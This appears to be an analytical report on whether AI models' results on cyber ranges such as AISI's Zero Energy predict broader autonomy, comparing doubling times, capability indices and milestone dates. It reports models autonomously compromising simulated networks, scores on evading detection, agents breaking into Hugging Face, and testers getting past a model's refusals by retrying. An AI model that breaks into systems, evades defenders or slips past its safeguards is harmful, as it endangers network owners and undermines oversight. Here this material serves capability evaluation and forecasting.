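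By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, while GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, but completing Cooling Tower was new. The date of a milestone can therefore depend on which version of a model the testers received.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts inside the network, nobody is watching for attacks, and it isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it set out to build harder ones.

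### Zero Energy

The hardest of these new ranges is Zero Energy, whose results AISI published on 1 December. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted route for the attacker. AISI gave each model only the objective of taking control of the research part of the network.

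Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The success rates can't show which Astra model is better, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost well under half as much.

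Succeeding in all 12 attempts matters more for autonomy than the fastest run, because it means the result doesn't depend on picking the best of many tries. Twelve attempts is a small sample, though, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would do this about 5% of the time. Even 78% would be very high for a task with this many connected steps.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It is much closer to a research project than to a search through known types of flaw, although the models had a precise goal and could tell when they had reached it.

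AISI is open about the test's limits, some of which matter much more than others to a forecast of autonomy:

- With the cyber safeguards off, the results don't show what the public versions will do for an ordinary user, but for a question about underlying ability this was the right choice.
- The range had automated protection but no active defenders. This is probably the most important limit, because the models never had to work under the threat that one bad move would end the job.
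- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI treats the position as similar to already having a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about working through a network than about breaking in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two separately.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that this cuts both ways, because a small network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

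AISI also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons. It still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. That seems right for this network, but the models might do worse on a real one, where defenders may be watching.

### Why a test beaten at first use says little about speed

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Building a range and solving it are different tasks, which limits the comparison some news coverage made between the five months of building and the five hours of the quickest run.

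A move from no successes to all successes can make progress look larger than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra by September. On METR's curve with β = 0.6, a model needs about 7.3 doublings to go from 10% to 90% success on tasks of a given length. At AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling, this would take nearly three years, but it seems to have happened in about two months.

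That curve falls gently because it averages over many tasks, some of which a model always solves and some of which it never solves. It doesn't apply to one range, because on a single task a model can go from never succeeding to always succeeding by getting past one obstacle. The Zero Energy result is therefore compatible with a small improvement that got the model past such an obstacle.

The results are equally compatible with a small or a huge difference in ability between the two models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving the range takes an ability of 100. The older model could be at 95 and the newer one at 105, or they could be at 40 and 300, and the table of successes would be the same. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts,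 so the failure may partly reflect the test setup.

Saturation causes a similar problem at the top of the scale, where small and large improvements produce the same score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. On a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, it scored 39.0%. The old test had clearly stopped measuring progress, but the lower score on the new one is harder to interpret because the new flaws may be more difficult or the model may have seen some of the old ones in training.

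Testers can measure the speed of progress much better with a test that models pass gradually. AISI recorded partial scores on The Last Ones for a year and a half before any model finished it. A harder range could do the same, provided AISI had a way to score partial progress and ran several older models on it with the same budget. But a range takes five months to build. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they will go through about one doubling in that time, so the designers have to make the range much harder than the models they can test at the start could handle.

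### Which tests measure sustained work

Irregular's September 2026 assessment is useful here because it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tests of both isolated skill and linked work. Its largest suite, FrontierCyber, consists of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also sorted the challenges by how hard it predicted they would be:

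| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model solved an Elite challenge, so the suite can still measure further progress. Below that level, Irregular's predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to the models' results. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. So a model that starts solving Hard challenges hasn't necessarily become able to do longer or more complex work.

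Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, whereas AISI found that it broke into a network that AISI calls hardened. These findings could both be right, because an attacker on a network can look for a weakness in any of its parts or in how they fit together, while an Elite challenge presumably leaves far fewer options.

The contrast between Irregular's other two suites is more relevant to autonomy. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a whole multi-stage attack, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Scores rose much less on the small, well-scoped Atomic Challenges, from 85% to 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation and from 94% to 100% in attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.6 Sol already had most of the separate skills,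 so much of the gain in the scenarios probably came from combining them more reliably.

An older result from the same company supports this reading. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex, a model from December 2025, was strong on particular subproblems but could not carry out a full operation. The model usually had the individual techniques it needed, but was weak at choosing the right order for them and adapting over a long interaction.

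The Atomic Challenges also test evasion, or avoiding detection, and the two models scored almost the same on it, at 51% and 52%. An attacker would need this skill on a network with active defenders, but Zero Energy mostly didn't test it, so the Astra models' success there may not carry over to a defended network.

AISI's comparison of open models shows even more clearly that short tasks can overstate how well a model carries out long attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

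AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and many short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. Testers could check by giving the model that step as a separate task. If it succeeds there but repeatedly fails in the full attack, it probably struggles with planning or keeping track of its work. Improvement in those abilities would be much more relevant to other fields than improvement in hacking skill.

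On this evidence, the Atomic Challenges and most of AISI's short tasks test isolated skill. The horizons from Peters and Lyptus are closer to measures of isolated skill than their units suggest, because a ten-hour puzzle may take a person that long mainly because they have to learn an obscure technique. FrontierCyber is mixed, because one challenge may need a single good idea and another a long investigation. CyScenarioBench and The Last Ones measure sustained work more directly, though The Last Ones has a planted route to follow.

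Zero Energy is the best of these tests for forecasting autonomous research. Both Astra models had to find their own route, work for many hours and recover from failed experiments, and they did so on every completed attempt. Its main weakness for this purpose is that it covers only one network with one clear goal. A model that solves it repeatedly could still do badly on a month-long project where nobody can tell after the first week whether the work is going well.

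## Whether cyber and general scores rise together

If AI systems improve at hacking and other long tasks for the same reasons, their scores on both should grow at similar rates. AISI compared its 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks with one of 4.2 months for METR's tasks, which it calculated from METR's 80% horizons for frontier models since late 2024.

### Doubling times compared

With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to 167 hours (about a month of full-time work).

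| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | From 16 to 167 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8× | 8× | 27 months |
| Lyptus, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | 19× | 19 months |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9× | 34× | 16 months |
| METR's tasks, as AISI calculated | 4.2 months | 7.2× | 52× | 14 months |
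| METR's November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10× | 102× | 12 months |

If two horizons start out equal and double every 4.7 and 4.2 months, the faster-growing one will be about 50% longer after two years. The effect on dates is much smaller, since the month-long horizon arrives less than two months sooner at the faster rate. But the change in AISI's own estimate of the doubling time, from 8 months to 4.7, makes that date 11 months earlier.

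The data can't establish that software horizons grow faster than cyber ones. The 4.2-month figure falls within the range that AISI got for its own tasks when it left out one model at a time. Estimates from other studies also conflict, since Lyptus's long-run doubling time for cyber is longer than the one Kwa and colleagues found for METR's tasks, while Peters's is shorter.

We would expect similar rates if general improvement drives both, but they don't prove that it does. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. There may be an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in people. Or AI companies may work on each field more or less separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure every release improves in most of them.

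Suppose a company buys hacking data and legal data out of separate budgets that grow at the same rate. Its models' horizons in hacking and legal research could rise in parallel for years. If the company then stopped buying hacking data, only hacking would level off, but a forecaster who had relied on the similar slopes would expect both to slow down. Departures from trend are better evidence of a shared cause. If models that are unusually good at hacking for their release date are usually also unusually good at other things, a shared cause becomes much more likely.

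### Tasks that count on both sides

METR's horizon isn't a fully separate measure, because METR includes cybersecurity tasks in its suite. A rough calculation shows how much of the agreement this could explain. Assume that a third of the tasks are cyber tasks (an invented share), that they are spread evenly over all lengths, and that the overall horizon, on a logarithmic scale, is the average of the horizons in each field, weighted by the number of tasks. If cyber horizons double every 4.7 months and everything else doubles every 8 months, the overall rate is:

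(1/3) ÷ 4.7 + (2/3) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.154 doublings a month

The cyber tasks would have lowered METR's doubling time from 8 months to about 6.5, still well above 4.2. For the overall figure to be 4.2, the other tasks would need a doubling time of about 4 months by themselves. So the overlap probably explains little of the agreement in growth rates.

It matters more when one model makes a sudden jump. Under these assumptions, if a new model's cyber horizon quadruples and nothing else changes, its overall horizon rises by two thirds of a doubling, or about 60%. That would look like nearly three months of general progress at METR's usual pace.

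The Epoch Capabilities Index mostly avoids this problem because it contains almost no cyber benchmarks, according to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI's documentation for the index's single-field versions. The index also provides a check on METR's rate. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. The best general scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which equals 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. That is almost the same as the 4.2 months AISI calculated, but the check is only partly independent because the conversion relies on METR's results.

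The cyber measures overlap far more with each other. Epoch AI built its cyber index partly from AISI's short tasks, AISI's two older ranges, Irregular's CyScenarioBench and two benchmarks that Lyptus ran. Much of the jump Epoch AI found for Mythos Preview came from AISI's ranges and three other benchmarks. The index is therefore only partly new evidence for a forecaster who has already counted AISI's results for Mythos Preview.

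### How the cyber index works

Epoch AI's index uses a curve like METR's, with ability and difficulty in place of horizon and task length:

Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. For the cyber version, Epoch AI first estimates D and α for each benchmark by fitting all the benchmarks together, including 34 cyber benchmarks that the general index leaves out. It then keeps D and α fixed and estimates each model's capability again, using only the cyber scores.

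On a hypothetical cyber benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.3, a model with a capability of 155 should score 50%, and a model with a capability of 160 should score 82%. If a model with a general score of 155 gets 82% on cyber benchmarks like this one, its cyber score is about 160.

Epoch AI scales every domain version of its index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so cyber and general scores rising together is not evidence that the two abilities grow at the same rate. The first step of the method also gives each model a single capability for all benchmarks, which assumes that hacking belongs on the general scale. The index can still show one-off jumps, and it can show that one company's models do better at hacking than their general scores would suggest.

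### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on both scales

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were both ahead of Epoch AI's cyber trend. GPT-5.5 was ahead by about 3 months (90% interval: 1 to 5 months) and Mythos Preview by about 7 months (3 to 13).

GPT-5.5 did not stand out in the same way on the general index. Epoch AI scored it 158.7, while the trend for the best models on its release date was 160.1. The trend rises 14 points a year, so GPT-5.5 was a little over a month behind. GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version, scored 161.7, a little over a month ahead. Both scores are uncertain enough that either version could have been exactly on trend.

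Mythos Preview is harder to compare with the trend, because Epoch AI has no general score for it. The best substitute is Claude Fable 5, the public form of Anthropic's next model, which scored 162.5 in June, half a point above trend. If Mythos Preview had the same score in April, it would have been about 3 points above the trend at the time, or two and a half months ahead. This probably overestimates its lead, since it assumes that Anthropic's next model was no better. But the interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the top of that range would put Mythos Preview about five months ahead.

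Anthropic's version of the index leads to a similar estimate. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend line through its earlier models, which is about five months of progress at their usual rate. But those earlier models were behind the industry's best. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 2.2 points below Epoch AI's trend. Subtracting this leaves 3.6 points, or three months. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, so this is only a rough check.

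Mythos Preview was therefore probably ahead of trend in general capability as well as in hacking, but by less. A shared cause may have raised both scores, with another factor raising only the hacking scores. Two separate efforts may also have both gone well. The intervals are wide enough that the two leads could be equal, and two models are far too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

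METR's results don't establish whether cyber and general scores rise together. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, and it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI notes that this early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that Project Glasswing's participants used was much better. Including Mythos Preview only slightly shortened the doubling time AISI calculated for METR's tasks, from 4.2 months to 4.0. The general gain may have been small, or METR's tasks may have been too short to measure it.

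### Comparing models of similar age

Comparing models released within a few months of each other reduces the correlation that comes simply from both scores rising over time.

The table compares CyScenarioBench scores with Epoch AI's general scores for a few models released between November 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI collected the CyScenarioBench scores from several companies' reports and confirmed with Irregular that they were comparable. For Mythos 5, the table uses the general score of Fable 5, which is the same model with more safeguards.

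| Model | General ECI | CyScenarioBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 162.5 | 36.7% |

The order is the same on both measures, which is encouraging because CyScenarioBench requires long, connected attacks. But there are only four models. Two scored zero, and the other two are the newest and come from the same company.

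Adding general scores to AISI's results for open models gives another comparison:

| Open model | General ECI | Level on AISI's short tasks | Level on The Last Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | Opus 4.6 (general ECI 155.0) | Opus 4.5 (150.0) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 149.2 | Opus 4.5 (150.0) | Below Sonnet 4.5 (146.9) |

The general index predicts the cyber results fairly well, to within about three points where there is a clear match. Both open models do better on AISI's short hacking tasks than their general scores suggest, and worse on its long attack. The trend line for the best models reached GLM-5.2's general score almost nine months before its release, whereas AISI put the model four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven months behind on its ranges. For these two models, the longer test agrees better with general ability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that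 developers of open models optimise more heavily for benchmarks, and short tasks are presumably easier to optimise for, which may explain the difference.

A model's scores can differ considerably between two fields, even when both have plenty of tasks that a machine can check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has a general score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point difference between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress.

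The estimates for Mythos Preview imply a similar gap, roughly four and a half months, between its lead in hacking and its lead in general capability. A gap of that size therefore looks like ordinary unevenness between fields, and hacking need not be a special case to explain it. Forecasters should expect errors of several months when they infer progress in one field from a single model's results in another.

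Some of this unevenness persists from one model generation to the next. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software than expected from their general scores. They did worse at mathematics, although that gap may be narrowing. When an OpenAI model overtakes an Anthropic model for the leading cyber result, any change in the relation between cyber and general scores may partly reflect the companies' different strengths.

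A comparison within one company avoids that problem. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate in Irregular's scenarios more than doubled, and the general score rose by four points, or about three and a half months of progress in roughly two months. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own model evaluations, also tested both models on long knowledge-work tasks. Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons, although it presented its work less well. Hacking and other long work therefore improved together in this case. The units differ too much to show which improved more, but Astra's general score was very close to the long-run trend, so its success on AISI's hardest range did not require an unusual jump in general capability.

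### Research on a common capability factor

Psychologists have studied a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. They use factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates how well a few hidden variables, called factors, could account for the pattern in many scores. Researchers have since applied it to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

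One factor usually dominates the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. But the number of factors depends on the data and the method. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors, the largest of which explained only 33% of the variation.

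Release dates could produce much of this pattern. If release date accounts for 70% of the variation in each of two scores, and nothing else connects them, the scores will still correlate at 0.7. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different fields. It cautioned that benchmarks covering many years tend to show higher correlations, and gave METR's horizons, which start with a 2019 model, as an example. The same caution applies to Epoch AI's later remark that the logarithm of METR's horizon correlated highly with the general index before METR's tasks became too easy.

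Zhu's results suggest that dates are only part of the explanation. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. As a simplification, suppose that date also explains half of the variation in each benchmark. The correlation that remains among models of the same age is then:

(0.79 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.58

A correlation of nearly 0.6 is substantial. Zhu's own adjustment for date reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. That factor still dominated, but the size of the drop was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

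Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors predicted better than the average with the linear methods that fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A general index therefore seems to capture most, though perhaps not quite all, of what these benchmarks measure.

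If hacking behaves like those four, a model's general score should predict most of its cyber score. But none of the twelve benchmarks tests hacking. The closest is probably Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at the command line.

Some evidence suggests that the common factor is weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the largest component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models specialised for reasoning. If that is right, hacking would be a worse guide to other abilities now than it was in 2023. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor.

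*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how small samples can mislead. Scores on two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 among 18 models. With only seven models, two unrelated scores will show a correlation stronger than about 0.75, positive or negative, roughly one time in 20. Most comparisons between cyber and general scores involve even fewer models.

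None of these studies treats hacking as a separate field. No one seems to have published a correlation between cyber scores and other agent scores with release date held fixed. Epoch AI publishes the processed benchmark results behind its cyber index, so someone could subtract the trend over time from each model's cyber and general scores and correlate what remains. A clearly positive correlation across a few dozen models would be much better evidence of a shared cause than any agreement between doubling times.

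### What can pull the scores apart

A developer can change a model's hacking skill without changing its other abilities by the same amount. Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber skill of Opus 4.7, and the model's general score was still a point higher than Opus 4.6's. This is only weak evidence, because Anthropic gave no figure for the effect on cyber skill.

Opus 5, from which Anthropic withheld cyber training, is a clearer case. Its general score of 161.6 is within a point of Fable 5's, a gap that ordinary progress would close in less than a month. But Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5, was far better than Opus 5 at developing exploits, so an estimate of exploit skill based on general scores would have been much too high for Opus 5.

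Even so, hacking and general ability kept rising together from one Opus model to the next. Neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had cyber training, but Opus 5 was much better at exploit development, and its general score was almost four points higher. Withholding cyber training may therefore lower a model's hacking skill while still allowing hacking and general ability to improve together. Forecasters can account for this by comparing models with similar training policies, if developers disclose them.

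Specialised models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber create the opposite problem. Epoch AI records that model's result on one of the cyber benchmarks separately from GPT-5.5's, and warns that highly specialised models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field. If someone compares the best cyber score from GPT-5.5-Cyber with the best general score from another model, part of the gap will come from specialisation. The ordinary GPT-5.5 gives a fairer comparison because Epoch AI has both scores for it.

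Safeguards can also lower a public model's score without changing its underlying ability. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. A tester who counted Fable's blocked tasks as failures would conclude that Anthropic's models had become much worse at hacking just as they improved at other tasks. A sensible comparison would use Mythos's scores for hacking and Fable's for general work, although the biology safeguards might slightly lower Fable's scores on some science tests.

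Refusals can affect open models too. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. A tester who tried each task once and didn't read the transcripts would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

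## Whether cyber results come first

If cyber and general scores rise together, a hacking milestone at least confirms that AI is improving. It is more useful to forecasters only if AI improves at hacking before it improves at other long tasks, and if the milestone adds information that current general scores don't already provide.

### What cyber scores would have to add

Imagine two people who are each trying to predict the best general score six months from now. One knows today's general score, and the other knows today's cyber score as well. If the person with the cyber score makes smaller errors over many forecasts, hacking results have predictive value of their own. As an equation:

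General score in six months = a + b × (general score today) + c × (cyber score today) + error

A forecaster would estimate a, b and c from past models and then check whether c is reliably above zero. If c is zero, cyber results add nothing to the prediction beyond the general score. Economists call this a test of Granger causality. Despite the name, a positive result would show only that cyber scores help with prediction. The forecaster should measure each score as a distance from its own trend, since nearly all AI scores rise over time.

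Even a reliably positive c might be too small to matter. Suppose c is 0.2 and today's cyber score is five points above trend on Epoch AI's scale. The forecast then rises by one point, or about 26 days of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

Nobody has enough data to run this test properly. Each observation requires a model with both a cyber score and a general score, plus a general score from six months later. The table shows how strongly cyber scores would have to correlate with later general scores, after controlling for current general scores, to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

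| Observations | Correlation needed |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.28 |

If the true correlation were 0.3, a study would need about 85 observations to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With one new record model every two months, that would take 14 years. Including models from several companies would provide observations faster, but they would not be fully independent, because the companies tend to benefit from the same advances at about the same time.

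The general scores are also noisy. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, reports in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at recent rates, so it is too wide to reveal a lead of two or three months.

### Two years of dates

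With so few models, the order of events is the best available evidence. The table below pairs cyber milestones with other advances. The horizons come from METR's log of published measurements, and some of the mathematics entries come from podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

| Date | Cyber | Software, AI research and mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
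| June–August 2025 | XBOW tops HackerOne's US leaderboard; DARPA holds its final | AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad; METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours |
| November–December 2025 | Teams with AI agents compete in NeuroGrid | METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cyber capability | METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours; Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
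| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview's hacking results | METR's findings on the same model's AI research come out with the launch |
| May 2026 | AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower | METR gives an early Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours |
| July–August 2026 | AI agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Claude leads about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development |
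| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber capability | By mid-month, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | – | METR finds Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before; AI proves the Riemann hypothesis |
| December 2026 | AISI reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy | – |

In mid-September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that his field had once named two warning signs of dangerous AI. One was agents that break out and hack websites, and the other was AI that solves a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. He wrote that both had come true in the same summer and autumn.

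The Riemann hypothesis is another Millennium problem. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Four days later OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both releases came before AISI published the Zero Energy result.

Anyone can get almost any lead out of this table by choosing which events to pair:

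- From XBOW's first place to Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's research, hacking is 14 months ahead.
- From Opus 4.6's horizon to Mythos Preview's hacking results, software is almost seven weeks ahead.
- From the Millennium problem to Zero Energy, mathematics is at least 11 weeks ahead.

Nobody knows whether the two events in any of these pairs are equally difficult, so none of the gaps measures a lead. A fair test would have to choose the pairs before the results came in. The Zero Energy date is especially arbitrary. GPT-6 Astra was released in early September, and AISI published its result three months later, after spending five months preparing the range. If the range had been ready sooner, the milestone might have come in September.

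### AI research at Anthropic

The most promising evidence that hacking results come before broader autonomy is from April to August 2026. Mythos Preview's hacking results came out in April, and by August Claude was leading a quarter of the work at Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this estimate in September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff did them and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude "leads" a task, roughly, when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but over 90%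 of it was at least a collaboration with AI.

Claude was therefore rating Claude's own work, which is a reason to be cautious about the 26% figure. The rise from under 1% in February is more reliable, since a rater that was equally lenient throughout would still have shown a large increase. But this share can jump when many tasks move from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, even if the model's ability grows smoothly.

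The rise followed the hacking milestone, but it also followed the big jump in software horizons in February, which had already given forecasters a reason to expect more automated research. A simpler explanation for the gap between April and August is that staff need time to reorganise their work around a better model, so any good test result in April, in hacking or anything else, would have come before the change in August.

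METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of Anthropic's research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

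The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the argument.

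METR compared the year from October 2025 with the period before it, so the faster year began six months before Mythos Preview's hacking results. If general progress sped up that early, the hacking jump came during the acceleration and gave no advance warning of it. But an average over a year doesn't show when the pace changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. On either reading, hacking gains seem to coincide with general progress rather than precede it.

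### Mythos Preview's month of apparent lead

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model's cyber results on 7 April. METR didn't publish a time horizon until 8 May, which is why hacking seems to come first in the public record. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

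A month is an ordinary delay for METR. Sam Donahue lists release dates for earlier models in Donahue (2026), *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, and comparing them with METR's log gives these gaps:

| Model | Release or announcement | METR's horizon published | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
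| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 days |

Hacking will therefore seem to lead whenever a company publishes its cyber scores at launch.

Some general evidence about Mythos Preview was available before May. The reference page *METR* summarises findings from METR's tests of the model on AI research, which came out with the April launch. On an unpublished machine-learning task, the model rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. METR thought an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, test and implement them. It also found that the model judged ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and was overconfident in its conclusions. Readers could therefore learn on launch day that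 the model had improved at both hacking and research, though it still had obvious weaknesses in research.

Delay is only part of the explanation. According to Epoch AI, the early version METR tested was weaker at hacking than the one Anthropic's partners used, so the cyber and general results describe slightly different models. Anthropic must also have run its hacking tests some time before it announced the results. Without the dates of those tests, outsiders can't tell which ability the company noticed first.

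A model's skills all arrive together, so it matters more whether its hacking results predicted the general ability of later models. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It generally did better than the early Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR considered this consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, and thought the model probably couldn't automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. So two months after the year's most famous cyber milestone, the next model's general results contained no obvious surprise.

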